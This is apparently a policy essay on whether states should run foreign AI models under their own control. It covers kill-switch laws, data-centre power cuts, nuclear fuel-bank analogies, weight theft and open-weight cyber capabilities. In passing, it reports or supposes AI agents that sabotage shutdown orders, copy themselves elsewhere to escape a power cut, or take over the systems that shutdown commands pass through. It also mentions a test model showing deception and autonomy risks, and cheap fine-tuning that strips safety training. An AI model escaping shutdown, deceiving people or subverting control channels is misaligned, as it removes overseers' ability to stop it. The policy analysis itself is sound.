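The white paper points to two recent events in which data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more than 200 data centres, has had repeated trouble of this kind. On 22 July 2026 a high-voltage line failed there, and the data centres' own control systems moved more than 3 gigawatts of demand to backup power, according to The Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*. The year before, a substation fire had left some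 data centres on backup power for several days (Gottlieb, *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*), in which time an AI agent could do a lot.

During the July fault, demand suddenly fell by about 3 per cent on a grid that serves 13 states, and lights flickered for roughly ten minutes from Chicago to Boston and Miami. The grid recovered, but an official who deliberately disconnected a whole cluster of data centres would have to expect similar effects on other electricity users, and the computers would keep running on diesel.

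A host can cut the power more directly, because its staff can open breakers inside the building that shut off both grid and generator power. If the government runs the site, they don't need a court order. If a private company owns the building, the host may have the same legal problem as the United States, and it should settle who can order a shutdown before it needs one.

None of this helps if the agent has already moved to other computers. Colgan and colleagues say that cutting the power is unlikely to stop a system that can set itself up elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and order a shutdown. They list computing capacity outside American jurisdiction as one reason a shutdown might fail. From Washington's point of view, each host-controlled service abroad adds to that risk.

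### Shutdown laws in Britain and the United States

Britain has considered and rejected an emergency shutdown power. An amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would have let a minister shut down AI systems or data centres that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The minister would have had to give as much notice as possible, and operators could have challenged the decision in the High Court.

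Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. The government rejected it in September 2026, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026)). This is a fair point about models, but it doesn't justify leaving a dangerous system running on British machines. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposal but said that foreign suppliers already hold what amounts to a kill switch over Britain. A state that wants host control has to give its own officials the power to stop the service and keep that power from anyone abroad.

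On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment, aimed at learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The Lords added a clause on AI agents, and the bill returned to the Commons. Miller's *Cyber security* says the clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent causes an incident. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the government's clause would also let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. But nothing in the bill gives ministers the emergency switch that Sobel and Clement-Jones wanted.

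In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earn at least $500 million a year. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu wanted it passed before the year's session ended.

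The Homeland Security Department could issue an emergency order if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or if its unintended conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Orders would have to be proportionate, and might start by reducing the system's computing power or disabling a single feature. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and officials would check afterwards, so the government would get no direct access to the company's servers. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

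The bill would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it, the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that the company doesn't offer to others. It also seems to exclude host-controlled services, because a covered company must operate the system itself. However, the department would write the detailed rules. If those rules required a supplier to be able to shut down every copy it delivers, American companies could no longer sell closed models for use under host control.

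A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. A host that copied these proposals would have a clear chain of command but might not know how to cut the system's power.

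### The safety case for host control

If a service has no remote switch, there is no switch for anyone, including an AI system, to steal or misuse. Colgan and colleagues warn that a rogue agent might compromise the computers through which a shutdown order has to pass. If an agent took over a supplier's management system, it could spread to every customer through the supplier's remote paths. It couldn't spread this way to a service that had closed those paths, so host control may contain some incidents that no host could have prevented.

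Defenders of remote switches can reply that a channel carrying only a stop command is much safer than one carrying updates, and that jointly signed rules would make the channel harder to abuse. This addresses the worry about spreading, but someone who stole the stop command could still use it to stop the service.

The second argument is that a supplier state with a switch over many countries' AI could threaten their hospitals and power grids as well as their ministries. *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2024) made this objection to proposed controls in chips, noting that American policymakers would be outraged if a foreign government did the same to them. The usual answer is that a supplier state that abused the switch would ruin its own export industry. The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that a government may accept that damage, or not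 consider it in time. Customers would also have little recourse, since Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law forbids, without liability for the losses (Mondaq).

Staff on site can also act when software has failed. A remote operator needs a working network and trustworthy monitoring, both of which a rogue agent may have tampered with, but someone next to the machine can cut the power without either. A supplier-run data centre could also have local staff with the authority to do this. The difference under host control is that the staff don't need permission from an employer abroad.

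Finally, the host sees every rule change before it takes effect, which helps guard against accidents as well as sabotage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals worldwide. A host's test system would have caught the fault. Testing also delays security fixes, so the benefit depends on whether bad updates are more common, or more harmful, than late ones.

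### The safety case against host control

A supplier that runs a model centrally can withdraw it everywhere in an evening, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't recall copies that hosts control. This problem is realistic because developers keep discovering things about models after release. In July, a month after Claude Mythos 5 came out, testers found that it behaved alarmingly during cyber tests. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that Britain's AI Security Institute had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly without specific prompting. A host with its own copy would already have been running the model when these findings came out.

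The host could have switched the model off the same day and would have had good reason to, but it would have had to believe the warning. A state that wanted its own copy because it distrusted the supplier might suspect the supplier of exaggerating a flaw to get the state back onto a remote service. The host might also find the model too useful to give up.

Suppliers also lose the ability to watch for trouble. The summer's incidents weaken the case for supplier monitoring somewhat, since OpenAI's monitoring missed 700 of its own agents attacking another company. But those agents were in an internal test, and a company may watch its paying customers more closely. Even if a supplier's monitoring is flawed, most hosts would probably do worse.

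The problem is partly a shortage of experts. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building kill switches, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A ministry with only a few engineers on duty at night is even less likely to know. Outside experts could help. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute. The host would still have to recognise that it needed help and be willing to show outsiders its system.

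The hardest case is a host that deliberately misuses the service. Microsoft faced such a customer in 2025. In August, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

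Microsoft could do this because it ran the service in European data centres. If the unit had used its own machines in Israel with no remote path, the company could only have refused further sales and support. But the case also shows how weak a supplier's oversight can be. Journalists, not Microsoft, discovered the surveillance, and Microsoft said its review had not looked at the customer's content. The announcement came seven weeks after the first article, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of that article.

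Governments will draw different lessons from this case. People who objected to the surveillance saw a company finally enforce its rules. A defence ministry could instead see a foreign company switching off a military system during a war, which is a strong reason to want host control. A supplier that can stop abusive governments can also stop others, and it decides which governments count as abusive.

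### Twenty hosts or one shared switch

The arguments about recall and about misuse of a shared switch can be compared with some invented numbers. Suppose a developer finds a dangerous flaw in a model that twenty hosts run, and each host has a 90 per cent chance of shutting it down within a day. If these chances are independent, the probability that all twenty do so is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12.

Each host would need to be about 99.5 per cent reliable for all twenty to have a 90 per cent chance.

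Now suppose that one shared switch controls all twenty sites and also has a 0.9 probability of stopping them within a day. If it fails, all twenty keep running, so the average number of sites still running after a day is two, as before.

Wrongful use works similarly. If each switch, shared or separate, has a 5 per cent chance each year of stopping what it controls without good reason, the expected loss is

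- 0.05 × 20 = 1 site a year with the shared switch;
- 20 × 0.05 = 1 site a year with separate switches.

| | One shared switch | Twenty separate switches |
|---|---|---|
| All sites stop within a day in a real emergency | 90% | 12% |
| No site stops within a day | 10% | Almost 0% |
| Average number still running after a day | 2 | 2 |
| At least one wrongful shutdown in a year | 5% | 64% |
| All twenty wrongly shut down in the same year | 5% | Almost 0% |

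The averages are equal, so the choice depends on which extreme is worse. If one running copy could do most of the damage, perhaps by spreading to other computers, a shared switch is far better in an emergency. If the damage is proportional to the number of copies, a shared switch has no advantage on average. For wrongful shutdowns, separate switches are better if countries can help each other, because a state that loses its service for a week can borrow capacity from the other nineteen. If a shared switch shuts down all twenty at once, none has capacity to lend.

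The assumption of independence is doubtful. All the hosts would receive the same warning, and if it was unconvincing, many would hesitate together. With this correlation, the chance that all twenty act would exceed 12 per cent, but a large group would also be more likely to fail to act.

The chance that all twenty hosts act also depends on whether those that miss the first day are slow or unwilling. If each of them had another 90 per cent chance of acting on the second day, each host would have acted by then with probability 0.99, and all twenty with probability 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. With the same chance again on the third day, this would rise to about 98 per cent. But if one host refuses, it stays at zero however long the others wait.

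### Compromises that leave the switch with the host

A host could promise, in a treaty or a supply contract, to shut down a model within a fixed number of hours of a warning from a named body. The host would keep the only switch, so this would be compatible with host control. The duty is meant to make slow hosts act faster. If it raised each host's chance of acting within a day from 90 to 99 per cent, the chance that all twenty acted would rise from 12 to 82 per cent.

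*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends defining in advance the measurable capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to replicate itself, that trigger particular responses. Agreed triggers would leave the host and the supplier less to argue about in an emergency. The British amendment's drills are also worth copying, because they would show how long a shutdown actually takes. Its right to challenge an order in court is riskier if the system keeps running during the case. A host could instead shut the system down first and have the right to restart it after, say, three days unless the other side had produced evidence. The host should also check the signature on every notice, because otherwise anyone who could forge a notice would have the remote switch that host control is supposed to rule out.

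Read-only attestation would let outsiders check part of the host's promise. After a warning about a flawed version, other states could see from the machines' signed statements which hosts were still using it. A disconnected service could send the statements out on paper or through a one-way link, without giving anyone a way in. As with location checks, including a fresh random number in each statement would stop the host from sending an old statement.

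Attestation has two important gaps. It identifies the software but not what people are doing with it, so a host could use an approved model for mass surveillance and still send valid statements. It also covers only the machines that the host declares, so a copy of the weights on undeclared chips would produce no statement.

On-site inspectors could check for some of what attestation misses. They could count chips, examine selected logs with the host's staff present, and confirm that a shutdown had happened. They would have to live nearby, because in an emergency that lasts hours, an inspector who needs a visa and a flight would probably arrive too late. Secrecy would limit what they could see, and a defence ministry would probably allow much less access than a health ministry.

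Inspectors could also hold a stop button inside the building. This would fit the definition of host control, which concerns remote paths and rule changes, but many hosts would see little difference between this and a foreign government's remote off switch. The practical difference is that the host's guards could remove an inspector who tried to use the button, whether in a trade dispute or to stop a real abuse.

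If the host itself is misusing the system, inspectors mainly provide a warning. When the host hides a room from them or expels them, other governments learn that something may be wrong. Those governments could block traffic from the host's networks within hours, though this would also cut off its hospitals and businesses. They could withhold chips and updates, but the existing service might run for years without them. Their remaining options would be sanctions and force, as with any government that abuses people on its own territory.

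## The nuclear fuel bank and the spread of AI capability

If outsiders can do little about a host that abuses its AI, it matters how many states have such services and what they could do with the parts. Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear power for decades. Most states with reactors buy enriched uranium abroad, and some worry that a supplier will cut them off for political reasons. These states can build their own enrichment plants, but Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, points out that the same plants can make uranium for bombs with relatively small changes. One remedy is to make foreign supply so dependable that fewer states want their own plants.

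### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, keeps a fuel bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium (LEU) at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* says this is typically enough for one full load of a 1,000-megawatt reactor, or three partial refuellings. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan agreed in 2015 to host it. The uranium arrived in late 2019, in 32 cylinders from the French company Orano and 28 from Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom. Donors had pledged $150 million to set up the bank and run it until 2036, a third of it from the American investor Warren Buffett.

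Kazakhstan operates the bank, but the IAEA owns and controls it, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. Kazakh law governs safety and security at the site. The IAEA needed transit agreements with Russia and China because Kazakhstan is landlocked. The French shipment took more than four weeks and crossed Russia by train. A state that Russia had cut off might therefore need China's cooperation to get uranium out of the bank.

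A state can draw on the bank only if it meets the IAEA's conditions:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the fuel supply of one of its nuclear power plants.
- It can't get LEU on the market, from another government or in any other way.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA inspects its nuclear material.
- The IAEA's latest report concluded that it had not diverted any declared material.
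- The IAEA's board is not considering any problem with its safeguards.

The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets these conditions. The state then pays the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the uranium only as fuel for power reactors and needs the IAEA's consent to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on.

The plant told Kazakh media that no state had asked for any of the uranium since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The lack of requests is hard to interpret. A reserve can reassure states without being used, but this one may also have gone unused because the ordinary market works well. The bank also can't help a state whose fuel manufacturer refuses to work for it, because the stock is uranium hexafluoride, which other plants must convert and make into fuel for the particular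 reactor.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* presented the nuclear fuel bank as an alternative to building an enrichment plant. Harvey, writing around 2011, expected the bank to reassure states that wanted only electricity, but he thought it would do nothing to restrain a state that wanted enrichment for prestige or as a route to a bomb.

### Enrichment plants that the host may not inspect

Some states have enrichment plants whose central machinery they aren't allowed to see. In such a "black box" plant, the supplier builds and installs the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and the host's staff learn only how to run the plant. The European company Urenco supplied a plant in New Mexico on these terms. News Arena India, citing the US Congressional Research Service, reports that the American operating company's staff could not watch the sensitive equipment being installed.

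France accepted a similar arrangement. The French company Areva wanted Urenco's centrifuges for its plant at Pierrelatte but would get no access to their components or design, according to a 2005 trade report that Sortir du nucléaire reposted. A separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company, holds the classified know-how. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) explains that Areva and Urenco each own half of the firm. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) judges the black-box approach a viable way to use sensitive technology without spreading it.

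These precedents are less reassuring than they look, because the United States and France already had nuclear weapons and didn't need to steal a centrifuge design to get them. A harder test may come in Saudi Arabia, whose crown prince has said that his country would build a bomb if Iran did. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026 that opens a path to enrichment on Saudi soil. According to the Atlantic Council, any plant would reportedly be a black box run by American companies, and the two governments would decide whether they need it only after a two-year study. The agreement itself contains no black-box terms (FDD 2026), but two classified side letters may (Arms Control Association 2026).

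FDD, a Washington think tank critical of the deal, warns that Saudi Arabia could spy on an American plant or seize it, which might force a future president to destroy it. It also expects Turkey, Egypt and others to demand the same. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in its own 2009 agreement but may reopen that agreement if Washington offers a neighbour better terms.

A closed AI model on a host's premises closely resembles a black-box plant. For example, Cirrascale sells a sealed Gemini server that lets the customer run the model but not see its weights. Both designs protect the supplier's secrets and prevent the host from inspecting or repairing what is inside. But a leak has very different consequences in each case. After the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, Pakistan needed years to build working machines from them. Someone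 who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it.

### What an AI bank could hold

A bank for AI would have to stock either models or the chips that run them.

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the holder copy it? | No | No | Yes, in less than an hour |
| Does use consume it? | Yes, within a few years | Slowly, as chips fail | No |
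| Can inspectors count it? | Yes | Yes | Only the copies they know about |
| Does it keep its value in storage? | Yes | For a few years | Often for less than a year |

Copying is the biggest difference. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored in about 4 bits each, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Its weights therefore take up roughly

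2.8 trillion × 4 bits / 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

That fits on a portable drive, and someone could copy it in about 23 minutes at one gigabyte a second. The original would remain, so an inspector who came the next day would find nothing missing.

Because reactors use up their fuel, a nuclear supplier also has continuing influence over the states it supplies. A state that breaks the fuel bank's rules will need more fuel within a few years, and the IAEA can refuse to provide it. An AI model doesn't run out, so its supplier can withhold only newer versions, which matters much less to a state that already has the capability it wanted.

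Counting is difficult even for nuclear inspectors. In the early 1990s the world learned that Iraq and North Korea had pursued weapons despite ordinary inspections, which concentrated on declared material. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more access. It also lets them sample the environment over a wide area for particles left by nuclear work. An illicit copy of a model leaves no such traces, so inspectors would have to look for the chips instead.

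Chips are a better stock for an AI bank than weights because inspectors can count them and they wear out. A service with 1,000 chips that loses 5 per cent of them a year needs 50 replacements, so a reserve of 500 could supply one such service for ten years or ten services for one year. The bank would have to renew its stock regularly as better chips appeared. It would also need the United States to agree in advance that it could deliver American chips to a country even if Washington had since cut that country off. Without that agreement, the bank's host would break American export rules by delivering them.

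### A reason not to build

The argument that host control limits proliferation follows the reasoning behind the fuel bank. A state that is sure nobody can switch off the AI it buys from abroad has less reason to build its own or to buy from its supplier's rivals. The risk of states turning to a rival is real, since Malaysia considered Huawei's chips for its national AI service before the Americans made their offer.

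In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) makes the related argument that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves the activity to smugglers, offshore providers and private machines, where nobody can watch it. He points to DeepSeek R1, the open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite American chip controls. The example shows that denying access can fail, but China was trying to build frontier AI anyway, so it doesn't show that better access would have persuaded China to stop.

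Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, is a better example of what a dependent ally may do. Europeans relied on GPS, which the American military runs. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and it could still deny GPS to a region in wartime. European governments built Galileo over American objections because they wanted independence from GPS and also work for their space companies. Galileo opened for use in December 2016, after they had spent roughly €10 billion.

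In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal. By then the first test satellite for Galileo, Europe's own system, was in orbit. An earlier promise might have weakened the case for Galileo, but it would not have satisfied the governments that wanted their own satellite navigation industry. Having a second system also proved useful. When Galileo failed for almost a week in July 2019, most users hardly noticed, because their devices switched to GPS. Extra AI developers would provide the same kind of backup, but each would also be another place from which dangerous capability could spread.

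A simple calculation shows when a state should build. Suppose independence costs $1 billion a year and a cut-off would cost $10 billion. If p is the chance of a cut-off in any year, the expected loss from staying dependent is p × $10 billion. Building pays when

p × 10 > 1, that is, when p is above 10 per cent.

Suppose host control costs $0.3 billion a year and reduces the loss from a cut-off to $4 billion, because the service keeps running but gets no new chips or models. Suppose too that a state with its own AI loses nothing in a cut-off. The table shows the expected yearly cost of each choice in billions of dollars, with the lowest in bold.

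| Choice | 3% chance of a cut-off | 15% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access to a foreign service | **0.30** | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Foreign technology under host control | 0.42 | **0.90** | 1.30 |
| Fully independent AI | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |

Independence is now cheaper only if 1 < 0.3 + 4p, or p exceeds 17.5 per cent. A state that put the risk at 15 per cent would keep buying under host control, whereas without it the state would have built its own AI.

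This result assumes that independence would still cost $1 billion a year after a country had run a national service. But running one trains engineers, who could make independence cheaper. If the cost fell to $0.7 billion a year, the threshold would fall back to exactly 10 per cent, and host control would have prevented nothing. The calculation also leaves out prestige and fear. After the June 2026 directive, many governments may put the chance of a cut-off well above what they could justify from past events.

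### What a supplier can't undo

The first objection is that, after delivery, a supplier without remote access can only refuse further supplies. This may come too late if someone has already stolen or passed on the weights, removed the model's safeguards or sold the chips.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, provides the usual scale for measuring how well model weights are protected. It defines five security levels, each by the type of attacker it should be able to stop.

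| Level | Attacker | Attacker's rough budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur working for a few days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | A skilled professional working for a few weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading intelligence service, in a routine operation | $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable services, making this a top priority | $1 billion |

No AI company met even SL3 in September 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Companies have tightened security since then. Anthropic, for example, adopted stronger protections in May 2025 but did not claim that they would stop the most capable states.

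A host-controlled service may be better protected than the supplier's own cloud against attacks over the internet. The host can keep it disconnected, which leaves a hacker abroad no route in, or connect it and limit how fast data leaves. At one megabit a second, sending out 1.4 terabytes would take about 130 days, which gives the guards some time to notice. Neither measure stops an employee from copying the data onto a portable drive.

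The number of sites matters as well. Suppose twenty hosts each have a 2 per cent chance a year of losing their copy to a thief. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one loses it in a given year is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33 per cent.

Over five years it rises to about 87 per cent. If one host fails to carry out a shutdown, another reliable host still does some good by carrying out its own, but a single theft is enough to spread the weights because the thief can copy them for everyone else.

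RAND's levels also assume that the people running the site want to protect the weights, which might not be true of a host state. Its intelligence service could be as capable as the attackers that SL4 or SL5 is meant to stop, and it would have physical access to the machines for as long as it liked. Confidential computing makes copying harder, but researchers with physical access have broken some versions of it. A supplier that delivers a closed model therefore has to judge the host's intentions as well as its security. The supplier could give each host slightly different weights so that it could trace a leaked copy, though a thief might erase the differences by retraining the model.

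Removing a model's safeguards takes little money, data or time. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment that undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents, and a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough. This undermines any AI equivalent of the promise fuel bank customers make not to enrich their uranium further. A customer needs an enrichment plant to break that promise, but a host can retrain a model slightly with a small part of the computing power it already has.

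Gomes points out that closed models have the same weakness if their developer lets customers retrain them. The 20-cent attack used OpenAI's paid service for customizing models, so withholding the weights didn't prevent it. But a company that sells such a service can inspect the training examples and close the customer's account, whereas a host that holds ordinary weights can train them as it likes.

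Chips are easier to trace, but smugglers still move them in large numbers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of NVIDIA's advanced chips in about eight months. A host might also divert chips itself, by reporting working ones as failed and selling them. American licence conditions can require records of each chip, but someone has to visit the building to check that the records are true.

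### What anyone can already download

Host control adds to proliferation only if it gives people something they couldn't get elsewhere. Open-weight models are the obvious comparison, and Kimi K3 is a demanding one. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and, according to Anzen Research, its weights on 27 July. Holding the weights in memory takes at least 18 NVIDIA H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and users can rent that many from cloud companies.

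The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3's skill at cyberattacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. A model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and is scored on the stages it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at these tasks. But Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The leading models reached that stage for an average of 20 flaws.

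The other test used the simulated corporate network on which Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. In one of its ten attempts, it completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two strongest closed models did so in six and seven attempts out of ten. The institutes concluded from Kimi K3's one success that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would probably be harder to attack.

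Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The security company Irregular ran its own copy of the model for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and found it particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack.

These results weaken both sides' arguments. Refusing host control doesn't keep dangerous actors from getting any ability Kimi K3 already has. But a state that needs only those abilities can download the model and have a secure supply without an American company's help. The disagreement is about the abilities that the best closed models have and open models don't yet.

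Estimates of that lead are rough. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months, using an index that combines many tests. In July 2026 CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 lagged by about six months. Both figures describe general ability, and the lag may be longer for the most dangerous skills. The gap at the last stage of an attack, zero successes against 20, is large, but it comes from a single test of 41 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap, since a model trained on another's answers may not pick up the hardest skills. A host with its own copy of a closed model could distil from it for months without the supplier seeing the requests.

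A supplier could use the lag to limit the damage from theft by waiting six months before delivering each model to hosts. A thief would then gain little that wasn't already freely available. But the delay would also hold back the abilities a host needs to find flaws in its own systems, since these are the same abilities that other states don't want stolen. A host that wanted the closed model for cyber defence would therefore lose the lead that made it worth buying.

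The lag could also grow. Moonshot AI and its Chinese competitors publish their weights by choice, and they or their government could stop. Hosts would keep the copies they had, but closed models would pull further ahead of anything hosts could download, and who held the closed models would matter much more.

### Guaranteed access by contract

One alternative is to leave the model with the supplier but make the supplier's promises more reliable. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends negotiated guarantees of access. Britain designed such a guarantee for nuclear fuel, and the IAEA's board approved it in March 2011. Under this "enrichment bond", the supplier's government promises in advance to issue export licences if the IAEA certifies that the buyer has met obligations much like the fuel bank's conditions.

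An AI version of the bond would bind the supplier state. No promise from Anthropic could have done that in June 2026. Harvey favours the idea but concedes that no court could punish a government for breaking its word. He thinks the IAEA's certificate would still help, because a government that refused supply after the certificate was issued could be accused of acting for political reasons.

An AI bond would need a body that both sides trusted to certify the buyer. CAISI and AISI have the expertise, but each belongs to a government, and CAISI is part of the department that issued the June order. The body would also have to work quickly. A reactor can usually run for more than a year between refuellings, so a month-long decision does little harm. A hospital that depends on an AI service can't wait that long, so the bond would have to keep the service running until the certifier had decided.

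Many developing countries distrusted even the nuclear supply guarantees. In 2010 the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 states, rejected "any attempts aimed at discouraging certain peaceful nuclear activities" because of their supposed sensitivity. Its members feared that guaranteed supply would become an excuse to deny them technology. Partly for that reason, neither the bond nor the fuel bank requires a state to give up enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol. A guarantee of AI access that barred buyers from training their own models would probably meet the same resistance.

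### A jointly owned developer

Several states could instead own an AI developer together. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to train frontier models at a few heavily guarded sites. He expects that only the richest companies and states will be able to afford training. He thinks a joint project could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than one run by a single state or by big technology companies.

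Shared ownership has often given junior partners less than they expected. Russia's International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk sold 10 per cent stakes to Kazakh and Ukrainian companies, but its rules require majority Russian ownership. Ukraine's stake could not have protected its supply once Russia invaded. Iran bought an indirect 10 per cent interest in Eurodif, a French enrichment plant, in the 1970s. After the 1979 revolution, Iran and France disputed the contracts, and Iran never received any enriched uranium. Iranian officials have cited the experience ever since as a reason to enrich at home.

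Even friendly partners can lose access to a shared project. Britain helped to pay for Galileo and build it, but lost access to the system's encrypted signal for governments when it left the EU. It then considered building its own satellites, at an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped the plan in 2020.

A member of a joint AI developer would have host control only if it received its own copy of each model and could refuse changes to it. But giving every member a copy brings back the risk of theft. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) identifies this difficulty for any international body that develops and distributes frontier AI, because sharing the benefits widely could also spread dangerous technology.

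Germany's 2008 nuclear proposal avoided the problem by sharing the output but not the technology. A state would have given the IAEA sovereignty over a piece of land, where a group of countries would have owned an enrichment plant. One experienced company would have run the plant and kept its centrifuge designs secret from the other participants. An AI version would serve all its members from one neutral site and keep the model weights there. This would prevent any one member from switching off another's service, but no member would control its own. Germany's plan was never carried out. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* lists it among the more unrealistic proposals but considers it a useful model for a world preparing for nuclear disarmament.

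### Inspected pools of computing power

States could also keep their own computing and let inspectors verify how they use it. Belfield suggests an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, which would check that each country regulates frontier AI properly. Under a linked agreement, only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. The scheme would begin with a register that identifies every chip, then add records of each change of ownership and random audits. Several small states could put their chips in one inspected site, which would also leave fewer of them idle.

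This would be easier in one respect than controlling nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A few companies and governments could therefore enforce the rules at the factory. But he assumes that progress will keep depending on enormous amounts of computing power. If better algorithms let people train dangerous models on a few ordinary machines, he says, the case for his proposals would be much weaker.

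Gomes also wants an institution like the IAEA, along with chips that can provide proof of what they are running. He criticizes rules that apply only above a certain amount of training computation, because retraining a model to remove its safeguards takes far less computation than any such limit. Chip inspections can also miss this retraining, since an auditor can confirm that every chip is in place without knowing what the host has done to the model.

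A pool also works only if every major supplier insists on the same conditions. The Saudi nuclear agreement shows how these can weaken. For years American negotiators demanded that Saudi Arabia accept the Additional Protocol and forgo enrichment, and talks stalled over both points. The Trump administration dropped both demands. The Arms Control Association thinks it did so partly to secure business for American companies, while Saudi Arabia was inviting Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean firms to bid for its first two reactors. AI suppliers have the same incentive to relax conditions to win sales. If the United States sold chips only to inspected sites while Huawei sold them without inspection, the states with the most to hide would buy from Huawei, and American companies would press Washington to relax its rules.
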